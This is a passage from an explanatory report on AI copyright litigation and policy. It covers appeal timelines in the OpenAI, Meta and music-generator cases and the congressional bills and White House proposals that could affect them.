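*Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way. Montgomery-Reeves notes that both parties asked the trial judge to certify the questions. California judges have been less willing. Alsup refused Anthropic's request for an early appeal over its pirated library, according to Mondaq's *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review*. When the authors suing Meta asked to appeal, Chhabria warned them that the Ninth Circuit seldom grants early appeals (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory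 appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026)). Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that in July 2026 he decided they should wait until he could send the issue up with other cases in a "tidy package".

Judge Stein would have good grounds to certify a purely legal question, such as whether dilution counts, because federal judges already disagree about it. He would have weaker grounds to certify a ruling that depended on the details of OpenAI's evidence.

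The Third Circuit decided *Ross* nearly 20 months after the trial judge's ruling, and the Second Circuit took 23 months in the Google Books case. If Judge Stein ruled in spring 2027 and the loser could appeal at once, similar timing would mean a Second Circuit decision around the beginning of 2029. The Supreme Court decided the Warhol case two years after the Second Circuit did. If it also heard the OpenAI case and took as long, a final answer would come in about 2031. Most of the music suits could have settled by then.

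The Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when appeals courts disagree on the same legal question. A Second Circuit win for OpenAI wouldn't clearly conflict with *Ross*, because the Third Circuit stressed that Ross's software was not generative AI. Music could produce a clearer conflict, because Suno and Udio make similar products and face similar claims, but their main cases fall under different appeals courts. If the First Circuit ruled against Suno and the Second Circuit ruled for Udio, the same kind of training would be unlawful in Massachusetts and lawful in New York, and the Supreme Court would probably review the issue.

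### What could Congress or the administration change first?

Congress could settle the question for future training by amending copyright law, but it has little time to pass any of its current bills. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills on AI and copyright. The TRAIN Act, which has sponsors from both parties in both houses, would let copyright owners see a developer's training records to find out whether it used their work. This would help the music industry, because Universal and Sony had to sue Suno before they could see its training data, and smaller musicians can't easily pay to do the same. But the bill would not decide whether the training was lawful.

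The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, also aims to increase transparency. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, welcomed it. The COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would go further, according to Giella, by making developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Such a law could give songwriters and labels what they are asking the courts for.

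In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to let the courts decide whether AI training is fair use. It also supports letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". At present, rival labels that agreed on a joint price could be breaking antitrust law. An exemption could help independent labels and songwriters who are too small to bargain alone. It would help much less if the courts found training to be fair use, because developers would have no legal need to bargain.

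Congress could also create a compulsory licence, one of the options Giella lists. Developers could then train on any song without permission, as long as they paid a rate set by law. Songwriters already work under such a system for cover versions. Labels would be sure of payment but would lose the power to refuse, which lets them demand a high price or a share in a new product.

Any of these laws would probably pass too late to decide the existing lawsuits. Courts presume that a new statute doesn't change liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The administration can't change fair use law by executive order, but it could repeat its arguments to an appeals court.

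Congress has made more progress on imitations of people. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would require online platforms to remove AI-generated images of people who hadn't licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The White House framework proposes protecting voices as well. A federal right over one's voice could let a singer sue over a sound-alike track that section 114(b) allows. The right would belong to the singer rather than the label, and it wouldn't stop anyone from training on the singer's recordings.
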